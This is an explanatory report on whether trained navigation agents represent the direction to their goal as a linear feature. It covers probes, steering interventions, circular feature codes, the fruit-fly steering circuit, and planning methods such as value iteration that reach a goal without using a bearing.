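# Do trained navigation agents represent the direction to their goal as a linear feature?

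## The question and the terms it needs

A navigation agent is a program that moves through a real or simulated space toward a goal. Most current ones are neural networks, whose methods for finding their way were not written by anyone but came from a training procedure that adjusted millions of numbers until the agent behaved well. Interpretability researchers try to recover such methods by examining what a network computes while it runs. An obvious guess is that a navigation agent first computes the direction to its goal and then picks a move to suit. The question in this report is whether trained agents do that, and whether they represent the direction simply enough that a weighted sum of the numbers the network computes can recover it.

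*Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) examines a network that steers a mouse through a maze to a piece of cheese. At every step, the network receives a 64-by-64-pixel colour picture of the whole maze and chooses one of five actions: up, right, down, left, or do nothing. Suppose the mouse moves up and to the right until it reaches the cheese. Does some group of numbers inside the network stand for "the goal is north-east", and would changing those numbers make the mouse turn?

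Watching the mouse cannot settle this question. During training the cheese was always in the top-right corner region, so a network that headed for that corner would have collected the same reward as one that located the cheese. When the cheese later appeared elsewhere, the mouse sometimes went to it and sometimes ran past it to the corner.

### Policies, layers and activations

A policy is the trained network that turns what an agent observes into its next action. The mouse's policy passes the picture through 15 convolutional layers and outputs a probability for each of the five actions. A convolutional layer applies the same small set of weights at every position in the picture. Each layer computes weighted sums of the previous layer's outputs, then applies a simple non-linear step, such as replacing negative values with zero.

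A network's activations are the numbers it computes between its input and its output, and h denotes them written as one vector. One layer about halfway through the mouse's network has 32,768 activations, arranged as 128 grids of 16 by 16. The activations change with every new picture, but the weights stay fixed once training ends. A feature for goal direction, if there is one, therefore has to be a pattern in h that appears when the goal lies north-east, whatever the maze, and changes when the goal lies south-west.

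The mouse's network sees the whole maze at each step and can do without memory. An agent that sees only its surroundings usually cannot. A recurrent network deals with this by carrying a vector of activations, its recurrent state, from one step to the next, so that earlier observations can affect later actions. The agents that Lan, Hunt and Summerfield (2025), in *Goal-directed navigation in humans and deep reinforcement learning agents*, trained on small grid worlds are of this kind, with 100 recurrent units. (LSTM and GRU, two names that come up often below, are common designs for recurrent networks.)

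Roughly speaking, in training by reward, the agent acts, the environment returns a number, and the training algorithm adjusts the weights so that actions that turned out better than expected become more probable. The mouse's policy trained for 200 million steps in 100,000 mazes, earning 10 points for reaching the cheese and nothing for anything else. Other designers reward every step that shortens the remaining path. Other networks learn by imitation, such as a transformer that learned to predict a taxi's next turn from recorded routes. None of these training signals includes the bearing to the goal as a target, so if a network computes it, it does so because the bearing helped during training.

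### Bearing, route and next action

Three quantities answer to the phrase "the direction the agent is going", and they coincide often enough that people mix them up.

The agent is at (x_a, y_a) and the goal is at (x_g, y_g). The displacement is the vector from agent to goal, (x_g − x_a, y_g − y_a). The goal bearing is the angle of that vector, regardless of its length or any walls in between. The route direction is the direction of the first step on the shortest passable path to the goal. The next action is the action the policy is about to output, whether or not it is a good one.

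Suppose the mouse stands at a junction with corridors leading left and up. The cheese is six squares to the right and six squares up, but the only path to it starts to the left. The goal bearing is north-east and the route direction is west. If the policy is steering the mouse toward the top right-hand corner, and the path there starts with the upward corridor, its next action is "up", which differs from both.

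In an open room the three agree, apart from rounding to the available moves. Lan and colleagues point out that following the vector to the goal is always optimal in an open field, whereas obstacles force an agent to use what it has learned about which squares connect. An experiment run only in open rooms therefore can't distinguish a bearing from a route direction. Mazes are much better for this purpose because the shortest path often starts by leading away from the goal. The mazes in the mouse's world contain no loops, so exactly one shortest path joins any two squares.

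The same confusion arose earlier in neuroscience, where some models of navigation compute a straight-line vector to the goal and others compute the path. Howard, Javadi and colleagues (2014), in *The Hippocampus and Entorhinal Cortex Encode the Path and Euclidean Distances*, scanned people as they navigated through films of London's Soho, using forced detours to make straight-line distance and path distance vary separately. Brain activity correlated with both distances, in different regions and at different moments of the journey. These findings mainly concern distance rather than direction, but they are a useful warning for work on networks that finding a straight-line code does not rule out a route code in the same system.

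The next action can also be confused with the goal direction when actions are named after directions. The taxi transformer mentioned above outputs moves such as "N" or "SW", and most moves on a journey lead roughly toward the destination. A measurement that appears to recover the bearing to the destination may therefore be recovering the network's next move.

### Allocentric and egocentric directions

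A direction also needs a frame of reference. An allocentric direction is relative to fixed axes of the world, such as north and east, while an egocentric direction is relative to the way the agent is facing. If the goal is to the north-east and the agent faces east, the goal's egocentric direction is 45 degrees to the left. When the agent turns on the spot, the egocentric direction changes but the allocentric one does not.

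The frame an agent needs depends partly on its actions. The mouse moves up, down, left and right on the picture, and its actions don't involve a facing direction, so it can directly use a bearing in the picture's fixed axes. The simulated household robots in *How to Train PointGoal Navigation Agents on a (Sample and Compute) Budget* (Wijmans, Essa and Batra, 2020) can move forward 25 centimetres, turn 10 degrees either way, or stop. To choose a turn, such a robot needs to know where the goal lies relative to the direction it is facing.

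The two frames are harder to separate by experiment than to define. Dutriaux, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Disentangling reference frames in the neural compass*, note that any allocentric direction can be restated as an angle from some reference vector, such as the direction a person faced on first entering a room. To separate the frames in a brain-scanning study, they crossed four allocentric goal directions with four egocentric ones and tested all 16 combinations. In two regions where earlier work had reported an allocentric code, they found the egocentric goal direction and not the allocentric one. The same problem arises with a network if the agent nearly always faces north in the test episodes, because the two bearings are then nearly equal and no analysis of its activations can show which one it computes.

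### What "intermediate" requires

Under the loosest definition of "representation", the answer is trivially yes. *Use and usability* (2026), a survey of how several disciplines use the word, describes a first level at which any internal state that carries information about something represents it, whether or not the system uses that information. By that standard, nearly every hidden layer of the mouse's network represents the direction to the goal, because the layer depends on a picture that shows both the mouse and the cheese.

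The stronger claim, and the one worth testing, is that the bearing is an intermediate quantity between observation and action. For this to be true, the network has to compute the bearing from its input rather than receive it directly. The bearing also has to be distinct from the output, so that it stays north-east at the junction where the policy outputs "up". Finally, later layers have to use the bearing.

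The easiest requirement to overlook is that the network must use the information. *Representation in large language models* (2025) gives the example of a street map of Toronto, which carries information about the city even if its owner can only soak up spilled milk with it and so cannot exploit that information. Activations can likewise carry information that the network does not use. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) reports an example from networks that count objects in pictures. In the final layer, the count could be decoded with high accuracy from the activations belonging to the objects, but replacing those activations no longer changed the answer. In the middle layers, replacing the activations flipped the answer, although the count was hard to decode from them.

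A probe is a small model trained to predict a quantity from the activations of an already trained network. A linear probe uses only weighted sums of those activations, and a quantity it can recover with one or a few such sums is called a linear feature. High accuracy means that the information is present in the activations, but *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) warns that it may be left over from earlier processing and not used by later computation.

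An intervention changes the agent's activations during a run to measure the effect on behaviour. Ablation removes a feature to see what behaviour is lost, and steering sets it to a chosen value to see whether behaviour changes to match. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026) recommends this kind of test for connecting information found in a network to the network's behaviour.

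According to *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025), a genuine representation should be capable of being wrong, and steering can help test this. If an experimenter sets the supposed bearing feature to "south" while the cheese lies north, and the mouse then behaves in every respect as if the cheese were south, the feature has misrepresented the cheese's direction and the policy has acted on the error. The evidence is much weaker if the edit merely makes the mouse move erratically.

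### Supplied and inferred goal vectors

Many navigation agents receive the goal vector as an input. In the standard PointGoal task, an agent has to reach given coordinates, and a "GPS+Compass" sensor reports the agent's exact position and orientation relative to where it started. In one common design, described by Wijmans and colleagues, the software uses the sensor at every time step to restate the goal relative to the agent's current location, as a distance r and an angle θ. It converts these to the three numbers r, cos θ and sin θ, multiplies them by a learned matrix to get 32 numbers, and joins these to the processed camera image. The result enters the recurrent part of the policy.

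Recovering the bearing from those 32 numbers with a linear probe would show almost nothing, because the bearing was an input only one multiplication earlier. The probe would recover it almost perfectly even if the weights in that multiplication were random. The practice of supplying the bearing has continued. *Qwen-RobotNav Technical Report* (2026) describes 922,000 training samples in which a robot-navigation model receives the target's egocentric coordinates, distance and bearing angle. For agents like these, the interesting questions are about later layers, such as whether the network turns the supplied bearing into a route direction once the camera shows a wall.

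In the PointGoal setup of Wijmans and colleagues, the agent's input gives the straight line to the goal, but its reward depends on the change in path distance, which is the length of the walk that remains.

Some agents receive the ingredients without the finished vector. The "blind" agents of *Emergence of Maps in the Memories of Blind Navigation Agents* (2023) have no camera. They receive the goal's position relative to the start, their own position relative to the start, and their heading. How much remains to be computed depends on the frame. Subtracting one position from the other gives the displacement (d_x, d_y) along the axes of the start, forward and to the right, and a subtraction is already a weighted sum of the inputs. A linear probe could find that displacement in the raw sensor readings. For an agent that has since turned clockwise by an angle φ, the egocentric displacement is

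forward = d_x cos φ + d_y sin φ

right = −d_x sin φ + d_y cos φ

These expressions multiply inputs by one another, which no single weighted sum can do. A linear code for the egocentric displacement would therefore reflect some computation by the network. A fair comparison is to run the same probe on the inputs and see how much better it does on the later layers.

Other agents have to infer more. The agent in *Integrating Egocentric Localization for More Realistic Point-Goal Navigation Agents* (2020) receives the goal's relative position only at the start of an episode, and must then update its own estimate despite noisy movements. The grid-world agents of Lan and colleagues receive a noisy estimate of the goal's coordinates at every step, but an estimate of their own coordinates only when they stand on a landmark. Elsewhere, they have their last movement, hints from any adjacent landmarks,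 and whatever their recurrent state has retained. In ObjectGoal tasks, the agent receives only the goal's category, such as "refrigerator". *RobustNav* (2021) also omits the GPS+Compass sensor from this task, so the agent must find the object by sight before it can compute a bearing.

The taxi transformer analyzed in *World Modeling in Transformers* (Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas, 2026) is an especially clear case of inference. Its input consists of symbols for the origin, the destination and the turns so far, with no coordinates. To compute the bearing to the destination, the network must have learned where Manhattan's intersections lie and must track the taxi's position. The bearing is most readable at layer 16 of 48, well after the input and well before the output, about where one would expect an intermediate quantity.

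Any report of a goal-direction feature has to begin by listing the inputs the agent received. *On Evaluation of Embodied Navigation Agents* (2018) recommended that researchers state sensory input explicitly so that performance could be compared, and this information matters even more for interpreting activations.

### Why the answer matters

One reason to ask is that the answer helps predict how an agent will behave in a new maze. Suppose the mouse is in a maze where a dead end points straight at the cheese. A policy that follows the bearing to the cheese will tend to enter the dead end, while a policy that computes the route will turn away from it. A policy that habitually heads for the top right may do either, depending on where the dead end is relative to that corner. All three could have looked equally competent in the test mazes.

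Failures are ambiguous in the same way. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) observes that an agent may miss its goal while acting sensibly on a mistaken internal picture of the grid. We can't tell from the trajectory alone whether to fix that picture or the way the agent acts on it.

The other reason is control. If later layers rely on a feature that represents where to go, an operator could redirect the agent by editing that feature, without retraining. By changing just one of 32,768 activations, Mini and colleagues could often send the mouse to a chosen region of the maze, though not to every region. However, the activation they edited represents a location on a grid, not a direction.

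## What a linear code for goal direction would be

A linear code for direction needs two numbers, as a location on a grid does, even though an angle is a single number.

In the example used throughout this argument, the agent is at (2, 1) and the goal is at (5, 5), with x increasing to the east and y to the north. The displacement from the agent to the goal is (3, 4), its length is √(3² + 4²) = 5, and the goal bearing, measured anticlockwise from east, is 53.1°. A second possible goal, at (8, 9), has a displacement of (6, 8), which is twice as long but has the same bearing.

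### Why an angle needs a plane

A linear readout is a weighted sum w · h + b, where h is the vector of activations, w holds one weight per activation, and b is a constant. It returns a single number, which measures how far h extends along one direction in activation space. Suppose a readout returned the goal's bearing in degrees, measured from due east. Bearings of 359° and 1° are almost the same direction, and an agent should act almost identically for both, but the readout would have to return numbers 358 apart, so the activations would have to jump whenever the goal crossed due east.

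No choice of scale lets a single smooth readout distinguish every direction from its opposite. Let f(θ) be the number the readout returns at bearing θ, and assume that it changes smoothly as the goal circles the agent. Let D(θ) = f(θ) − f(θ + 180°) be the difference between the readouts at opposite bearings. Moving the goal halfway round the circle turns D into −D, so D must be zero at some bearing along the way. The readout returns the same number at that bearing and at the opposite one.

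Two readouts solve the problem:

c = w_c · h + b_c ≈ cos θ

s = w_s · h + b_s ≈ sin θ

In the example, the two sets of weights return a cosine of 0.6 and a sine of 0.8. Either number alone is ambiguous, since 0.8 is the sine of both 53.1° and 126.9°, but only one angle has both values, and atan2(s, c) returns it. The two sets of weights are directions in activation space that span a plane. As the goal circles the agent, the part of h that lies in this plane moves in a circle. Beckmann and colleagues read the taxi transformer's goal bearing from such a plane.

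A researcher who looks for a single direction in activation space that encodes goal direction will find at most half of the code. For example, subtracting the average activations for southern goals from those for northern goals gives only the sine axis, which separates north from south but has the same value for east and west.

### Features that form a circle

Some interpretability researchers have used "linear" more strictly, to mean that a network represents each concept along one line. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) argued against that claim in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*. They still count a feature as linear if it lies within a small subspace, but the subspace can have several dimensions that can't be separated into lower-dimensional features.

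Their statistical test counts a two-dimensional feature as reducible if some rotation and shift of its axes makes the two coordinates independent, or splits the feature into parts that never occur together. Latitude and longitude are their example of an independent pair. Displacement can also reduce to two one-dimensional features. If the x and y coordinates of both agent and goal come from separate random draws, the eastward displacement doesn't help predict the northward one. The cosine and sine of a bearing are dependent, because the sine must be 0 when the cosine is 1. If all bearings are equally common, rotating the axes leaves the same circle and the same dependence, so the bearing is an irreducible two-dimensional feature.

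Engels and colleagues found circles of this kind in language models. They used sparse autoencoders, which break activation vectors into sums of a few learned directions, and grouped similar directions. In GPT-2, the groups included circles for days of the week, months of the year, and years of the twentieth century. They then fitted a "circular probe" on prompts such as "Two days from Monday is". The probe consists of two weighted sums of the activations, trained to return cos(2πα/7) and sin(2πα/7) for day number α.

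They also used the probe to intervene on the models. They moved the activations for "Monday" to another day's point on the circle and replaced everything outside the circle's plane with its average. In early layers of Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, this shifted the answer almost as strongly as copying in the whole layer's activations from a prompt that named the other day. When they varied both the angle and the distance from the circle's centre, the results suggested that Mistral uses the angle to determine the day.

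A goal can lie at any bearing, but there are only seven weekdays, so it matters whether positions between the days on a language model's weekday circle are meaningful. Engels and colleagues thought they were, because "very early on Monday" lay slightly towards Sunday and "very late on Monday" slightly towards Tuesday. *Spokes, not a Ring* (Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim, 2026) reproduced these shifts but doubts that interpretation. In Llama-3.1-8B, naming a clock time moved the activations by at most 6.3° around the circle, while neighbouring days were 44° to 60° apart. Pushing an activation halfway to the next day changed the model's predicted hour by less than 0.02 hours, while a push of the same size outside the circle's plane changed it by more than an hour. Moving steadily around the circle at an early layer also changed the output in steps, with little change near each day and rapid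 change between days.

Gupta and colleagues left continuous concepts for later work, so their result does not transfer directly to bearings. Still, an agent that chooses among eight moves could plausibly have eight separate direction states. Fitting a plane to the activations would not reveal this, because the average activations for eight groups of bearings can form a ring whether or not the network uses the directions in between. Setting the bearing in small steps would be more informative, since the agent's path should turn smoothly if the code is continuous and in jumps if the states are separate.

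### Three rival formats

Instead of cosine and sine, a network could store the displacement, four separate features for "right", "up", "left" and "down", or a ring of units that each respond most to one bearing. The table shows what each format would contain for the two goals. The four features here are either on or off, and the ring has eight units, whose bearings are spaced 45° apart starting at 0°.

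| Format | Goal at (5, 5) | Goal at (8, 9) |
|---|---|---|
| Cosine and sine | 0.6, 0.8 | 0.6, 0.8 |
| Displacement | 3, 4 | 6, 8 |
| Right, up, left, down | 0, 1, 0, 0 | 0, 1, 0, 0 |
| Ring of eight units | 1.60, 1.99, 1.80, 1.14, 0.40, 0.01, 0.20, 0.86 | the same |

Only the displacement changes with distance, so an experimenter can identify it by moving the goal along a straight line away from the agent.

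The four features "up", "down", "left" and "right" are harder to distinguish from a cosine-sine code. Suppose they are graded, so that "up" equals sin θ when that is positive and zero otherwise, and similarly for the rest. Then "right" minus "left" is exactly cos θ and "up" minus "down" is exactly sin θ, so a cosine-sine probe would recover the bearing perfectly. If instead only the nearest of the four is ever on, the probe will return 90° for every bearing between 45° and 135°. With all bearings equally common, its errors are spread evenly between 0° and 45°, so the median error is 22.5°. A median error of around 20° therefore can't distinguish a rough continuous code from four on-off features. The pattern of errors is better evidence, because on-off features produce almost no error when the goal is due north and the largest errors when it lies along a diagonal.

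A linear probe can also score poorly because it is trained to predict the wrong quantity. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) describes a case where two on-off features share a single dimension with opposite signs. The best linear decoder explains only half the variance of each feature, however rarely they are active. A decoder that sets negative values to zero recovers nearly all the variance once the features are rare enough. A network could likewise store "goal to the right" and "goal to the left" on one axis. A linear probe for "goal to the right" would then get a middling score, although a linear probe for "right" minus "left" would make no errors.

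In the ring, the unit that prefers bearing θ_i has activation 1 + cos(θ − θ_i). Multiplying each unit's activation by cos θ_i and summing over the units gives 4 cos θ, which is 2.4 in the example. The same procedure with sines gives 4 sin θ, which is 3.2. Dividing both by four returns 0.6 and 0.8, so the ring contains the cosine-sine plane. With tuning this broad, all the information about the bearing lies in that plane. Narrower tuning would spread the bearing over more dimensions, and removing the plane would then leave some information about direction behind.

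### Displacement comes free with positions

The blind agents' displacement was already a weighted sum of their sensor readings, and the same can be true of activations deep inside a network. Suppose that both the agent's position a and the goal's position g are linearly readable there. For the x coordinates, this means that there are weights u and v such that

a_x = u · h + b_u

g_x = v · h + b_v

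Subtracting the first line from the second gives

g_x − a_x = (v − u) · h + (b_v − b_u)

The right-hand side is another weighted sum of the same activations, with weights v − u, and the same holds for y. A probe trained to predict displacement will learn these weights and output (5 − 2, 5 − 1) = (3, 4), even if the network itself never subtracts one position from the other.

This makes a readable displacement weak evidence, because positions are often readable themselves. Beckmann and colleagues averaged the taxi transformer's activations at each intersection and predicted latitude and longitude using weighted sums of these averages. On intersections held out from the fitting, the predictions explained 98.8 per cent of the variance in both coordinates, compared with 53 and 47 per cent for an untrained network of the same design. They note that this experiment does not show that the model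 uses the coordinates. If the destination's coordinates were equally readable from the same activations, the displacement would be too, whether or not the model represented goal direction separately.

*The Long Delay to Arithmetic Generalization* (2026) describes a similar problem in networks that receive numbers digit by digit. The remainder of a base-8 number after division by 8 is its last digit, and a randomly initialized encoder separated these remainders into distinct clusters as the trained one did. The two encoders differed only on a target that combined several digit positions, which the trained encoder separated and the random one did not. The paper concludes that a probing result counts as evidence of learning only after comparison with two baselines, one on the raw inputs and one on a random network. In navigation, a displacement probe should be compared with the same two baselines,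 plus a third that subtracts the readable positions from each other.

Later layers may still use the displacement even if no earlier unit holds it. A unit in the next layer whose incoming weights are v − u responds to the displacement directly. *Latent computing by biological neural networks* (2025) argues that a brain network does not need to track a variable explicitly when simple projections give enough information for the behaviour. Such projections are enough in an open room with four actions. The output layer can score "right" by g_x − a_x, "up" by g_y − a_y, and "left" and "down" by the negatives of these, and the agent takes the action with the highest score. For the displacement (3, 4), that action is "up". The output weights do the subtraction, and no layer between the input and the output contains a separate goal vector.

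### The bearing has to be computed

To get from displacement to bearing, the network has to discard the distance. The usual way is to divide the displacement by its length, which gives the unit vector (g − a)/‖g − a‖. For the first goal this is (3, 4)/5 = (0.6, 0.8), and for the second it is (6, 8)/10, which is the same vector.

No weighted sum of the positions can give the unit vector from the agent to the goal. For an agent at (2, 1), goals at (5, 5) and (8, 9) lie in the same direction, (0.6, 0.8). A weighted sum that returns the same value for both goals must return it for every goal on the line through them. That line also passes through (−1, −3), on the far side of the agent, where the correct direction is (−0.6, −0.8). The network therefore needs a non-linear step. Units that set negative values to zero can approximate the division by distance, and more units allow a closer approximation.

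"Linear" here describes how the network stores a quantity, not how it computes that quantity. The network can store a bearing linearly at layer 16 even though no linear operation could have produced it from the positions at layer 1. A linear code for bearing would therefore be better evidence of an intermediate computation than a linear code for displacement.

The usual way of scoring a bearing probe can hide whether a network represents direction or only displacement. If a network represents only the displacement to the goal, and goals are spread evenly over a disc centred on the agent, the best weighted sum for cos θ is a fixed multiple of the eastward displacement and explains 8/9 of the variance. The best weighted sum for sin θ is the same multiple of the northward displacement. Applying atan2 to the two sums cancels the multiple and gives the exact angle. The probe then has zero angular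 error, even though atan2 performed the non-linear step outside the network.

A better check is to measure the length of the readout, √(c² + s²), as the goal moves farther away along a nearly fixed bearing. The length stays at about 1 if the network stores the bearing, but grows by about 70% between (5, 5) and (8, 9) if it stores the displacement.

An egocentric bearing requires another non-linear step, because it involves products, as the blind agents' egocentric displacement did. If the agent's heading is H, the egocentric bearing is θ − H, and

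cos(θ − H) = cos θ cos H + sin θ sin H

sin(θ − H) = sin θ cos H − cos θ sin H

An agent facing north has H = 90°, so cos H = 0 and sin H = 1. In the example, the two lines give 0.8 and −0.6, which are the cosine and sine of −36.9°, so the goal is 36.9° to the agent's right.

A weighted sum of the separate sines and cosines can't replace these products, as four cases prove. When goal and heading are both north or both south, the goal is straight ahead and cos(θ − H) = 1. When one is north and the other south, the goal is behind and cos(θ − H) = −1. In a weighted sum, goal and heading contribute separately, so the total over the two matching cases has to equal the total over the two mismatched ones, but the correct totals are 2 and −2.

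Finding a circular code does not show how later layers use it. In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) asked Llama-3.1-8B questions such as "what month is six months after August?" They found that the model adds six and eight to get fourteen, then converts fourteen to February, even though it represents months on a circle and could in principle rotate six places. When they copied the relevant activations from month questions into ordinary addition prompts, the model output the predicted sum in over 60 per cent of cases (counting answers that were too large by exactly 100) and never output a month. A navigation agent that represents bearings on a perfect circle might likewise choose its turns without using rotation.

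### A steering circuit in the fruit fly

Simple units can multiply two signals by adding them and applying a non-linearity. Squaring a sum, for instance, gives (x + y)² = x² + y² + 2xy, which contains the product. The fruit fly turns an allocentric goal direction into a left or right turn in much this way, according to Mussells Pires, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Converting an allocentric goal into an egocentric steering signal*, and Westeinde, Kellogg and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming a head direction signal into a goal-oriented steering command*.

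Both groups fixed a fly in place and let it walk on a ball inside a virtual environment, where a bright bar served as a distant landmark like the sun. Flies in this setup often walk in one arbitrary direction for a long time. The goal is therefore a direction to hold, not a place to reach, and the circuit receives its goal angle as an input.

Mussells Pires and colleagues recorded two groups of fly cells, EPG and FC2, that each represent an angle by the position of a bump of activity. When they abruptly moved the bar by 90°, the EPG bump moved by about 90°, as a heading signal should, while the FC2 bump stayed in place on average, as a goal signal should. When they used a laser to place the FC2 bump at two positions about 180° apart, the flies adopted headings that differed by 166° on average.

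A third group, the PFL3 cells, receives both signals. Mussells Pires and colleagues modelled the firing rate of one such cell as

f( cos(H − H_pref) + d cos(G − G_pref) )

Here H is the fly's heading and G its goal angle. H_pref and G_pref are the heading and goal angle that excite this cell most, d is the relative strength of the goal input, and f is a non-linear function whose form comes from the cells' measured responses. The formula accounted for 95 per cent of the variance in the averaged firing rates. Some PFL3 cells project to the right side of the brain and others to the left. In the model, the turning signal is the total on the right minus the total on the left.

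The two totals differ because the right and left cells have their preferred headings shifted in opposite directions, by 67.5° each way in the model of Westeinde and colleagues. Squaring can stand in for f to show what follows. Take N cells on each side with evenly spaced goal preferences, and call the shift δ. The squared terms add up to the same constant on both sides, and the products add up to N d cos(H − G − δ) on the right and N d cos(H − G + δ) on the left. The difference is

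2 N d sin δ sin(H − G)

This is a sine wave in the egocentric error, and it is zero when the fly faces its goal. For a fly facing north with a goal angle of 53.1°, H − G is 36.9°, so the signal is positive and the fly turns right. If f were linear, the cosines on each side would cancel around the ring, leaving no turning signal. In recordings by Westeinde and colleagues, the goal changed the strength of a cell's heading tuning in its firing rate but not in its membrane voltage, which suggests that the non-linearity is in the step that converts voltage into spikes.

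Mussells Pires and colleagues found that stimulating PFL3 cells on one side made flies turn towards that side. *Neural circuit mechanisms for steering control in walking Drosophila* traces the circuit to DNa02, a steering neuron that receives direct input from PFL3 cells.

A sine is also zero at 180°, so a fly facing directly away from its goal would get no turning signal from PFL3 cells alone. Westeinde and colleagues found that flies turn fast in that orientation. They attribute the fast turning to PFL2 cells, whose heading input is shifted by 180° and which are most active when the fly faces away from its goal.

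## How an agent could reach a goal without using a bearing

The fly's steering circuit receives a goal angle, but a trained network may not contain one, because several well-known procedures reach a goal without computing its direction. You often can't tell from the finished route which procedure produced it. *Library of Layers (LoL)* (2026) trains a transformer on 7.2 million loop-free mazes, each written out with five solving strategies. All five end with the same path, since each maze has only one path from start to goal. But breadth-first search visits squares in order of their distance from the start, while dead-end filling begins by crossing off squares that may be far from both the start and the goal.

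### One wall with one opening

A small grid can show how the candidates differ. Its x coordinates run from 0 to 6 and its y coordinates from 0 to 4, and the agent can move one square north, south, east or west. A wall fills column x = 3 except for one opening. The agent (A) is at (2, 1) and the goal (G) is at (5, 1).

```
        opening at y = 4      opening at y = 0

y = 4    . . . . . . .         . . . # . . .
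y = 3    . . . # . . .         . . . # . . .
y = 2    . . . # . . .         . . . # . . .
y = 1    . . A # . G .         . . A # . G .
y = 0    . . . # . . .         . . . . . . .
```

The displacement is (3, 0) in both versions, so the goal bearing is due east. The shortest route starts north and takes 9 moves when the opening is at y = 4, but starts south and takes 5 moves when the opening is at y = 0. An agent that only follows the bearing hits the wall in both versions.

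### Comparing two maps

A network that sees the whole grid can hold one map of the agent's place and another of the goal's. Call these maps A and G, each with a 1 at the occupied square and 0 everywhere else. The network can score each action by comparing them:

score(action) = Σ_s Σ_δ A(s) · W_action(δ) · G(s + δ)

Here s runs over the squares, δ runs over the possible offsets between two squares, and W_action is the action's learned template, with one weight per offset. Because each map contains a single 1, the sum reduces to W_action(3, 0), the weight for a goal three columns to the east. If training has made this weight larger for "east" than for any other action, the agent goes east.

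Nothing between the maps and the scores represents an angle. But if W_east(δ) were the cosine of the offset's direction and W_north(δ) its sine, the scores would be the cosine-sine code of the previous section. Whether the network computes a bearing would then depend on whether later layers use the two scores as a direction or as a finished choice of move.

Map comparison breaks down at walls. The two maps are identical in both versions of the grid, so the comparison returns "east" in both.

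### Ranking the neighbouring squares

An agent can also choose its next square just by finding the one with the smallest distance to the goal, if it has that distance for each square next to it. With the opening at y = 4, the squares to the north, south and west of the agent are 8, 10 and 10 moves from the goal, so it goes north. With the opening at y = 0, the same squares are 6, 4 and 6 moves away, so it goes south.

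The only difficulty is getting the numbers. Straight-line distances don't work. The agent is 3 units from the goal, the squares to its north and south are √10 ≈ 3.16 units from the goal, and the square to its west is 4 units from the goal. Every available step would take the agent farther from the goal, so it stays where it is.

In *Spectral Journey*, Cohen, Gromov and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer that seems to have learned more useful distances. Its input was a shuffled list of the links in a graph of 3 to 10 nodes, followed by a start and a target, and its output was a shortest path, one node at a time. Two layers were enough for this task. In the second layer, one attention head (a component that selects which earlier symbols to read from) read the links that contain the current node, and another read the links that contain the target.

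The network's representations of the links correlated strongly with a spectral embedding, a standard way to give the parts of a graph coordinates. The embedding uses certain eigenvectors of the matrix D − M, where M records which items are connected and D records how many connections each item has. These eigenvectors assign similar numbers to items that are well connected to each other. Cohen and colleagues applied a normalized version to the links, counting two links as connected if they share a node. They then wrote an ordinary program that always picks the next node by the smallest distance in this embedding. The program solved 99.32 per cent of the test graphs, and the network solved 99.42 per cent.

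The near-equal scores show that the procedure is good enough for the task. The attention patterns and the correlation are indirect evidence that the network follows it. Either way, there was no bearing to compute, because these graphs have no coordinates and the experimenters relabelled the nodes at random. The network made most of its errors where other paths were only slightly longer than the shortest one, as expected if its distances were approximate.

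### Spreading distances outward from the goal

A network that sees the whole maze can compute exact distances. Give the goal the number 0, mark every other square as unknown, and then repeatedly apply

d(s) = 1 + min d(neighbour)

where the minimum runs over the squares that the agent can reach from s in one move. The first round gives a 1 to the squares next to the goal, the second round gives a 2 to their neighbours, and so on. The agent steps to the neighbour with the smallest number, as above.

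With the opening at y = 4, the numbers reach the opening in round 5 and the square north of the agent in round 8. With the opening at y = 0, they reach the square south of the agent in round 4. A network with room for only six rounds would therefore solve the second version but not the first, because no number would have reached a square next to the agent, even though the straight-line distance to the goal is the same in both.

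This rule is a special case of value iteration, a general method for planning:

V_{n+1}(s) = max_a [ R(s, a) + γ Σ_{s′} P(s′ | s, a) V_n(s′) ]

V_n(s) is the estimated value of state s after n rounds, R is the reward for taking action a, P is the probability of landing in s′, and γ discounts later rewards. If every move has a reward of −1, moves never fail and γ = 1, then V = −d and the formula becomes the distance rule.

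Tamar, Wu and colleagues built this computation into a neural network in *Value Iteration Networks* (2016). A convolutional layer with one channel per action computes the part in square brackets, and the next step keeps the largest value across channels at each square. The network repeats both steps K times with the same weights. The final layers receive only the result at the agent's own square. After training on shortest paths, the network had learned to assign a reward that was high at the goal, very negative at obstacles and slightly negative elsewhere. The resulting values rose towards the goal along routes around the obstacles. An experimenter could use such a map to read the route direction at any square, not just the agent's.

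On new 28-by-28 grids with random obstacles, this network reached the goal 97 per cent of the time. Tamar and colleagues compared it with networks that had no repeated spreading. One had a first-layer filter that spanned the whole map, so information about the goal could reach every square at once, as in the map comparison above. It succeeded 97.3 per cent of the time on 8-by-8 grids but only 76.6 per cent on 28-by-28 ones. Yet it chose the wrong move slightly less often than the value iteration network did, on 9 per cent of moves against 11. Tamar and colleagues explain that it had learned the easily predictable parts of a journey but failed to complete the whole journey. A score averaged over moves can make a network look as if it finds routes when it doesn't, because some moves, such as the step from (2, 1) in the wall example, matter far more than most others.

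An ordinary deep network could in principle learn the same spreading computation, but repeating the same weights makes it easier to learn. With a fifth of the training data, success on 16-by-16 grids fell from 98.2 to 91.9 per cent when Tamar and colleagues let each of the K repetitions have its own weights.

Spreading value from the goal fails when there are too few rounds. *Scaling up and Stabilizing Differentiable Planning with Implicit Differentiation* (2022) notes that a longer planning horizon needs more iterations for value to reach the remaining positions. Path length also limits language models that read pictures of mazes, according to *From Pixels to BFS* (2026). GPT-5.5 solved 96 per cent of the paper's mazes, but the models gave up when the path was too long to enumerate within their output budget. Learned values can also be wrong. *Towards real-world navigation with deep differentiable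 planners* (2021) found that value iteration networks often got trapped in a local minimum and stopped moving, as the agent in the wall example does when it uses straight-line distances.

### Filling in dead ends

Dead-end filling finds a path by repeatedly filling in any open square, other than the start and the goal, that has at most one open neighbour. When no more squares can be filled, the remaining open squares form the path.

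The procedure leaves the grid above unchanged, because both rooms are open and every square has at least two open neighbours. More generally, it can't break a loop, because no square on a loop is a dead end.

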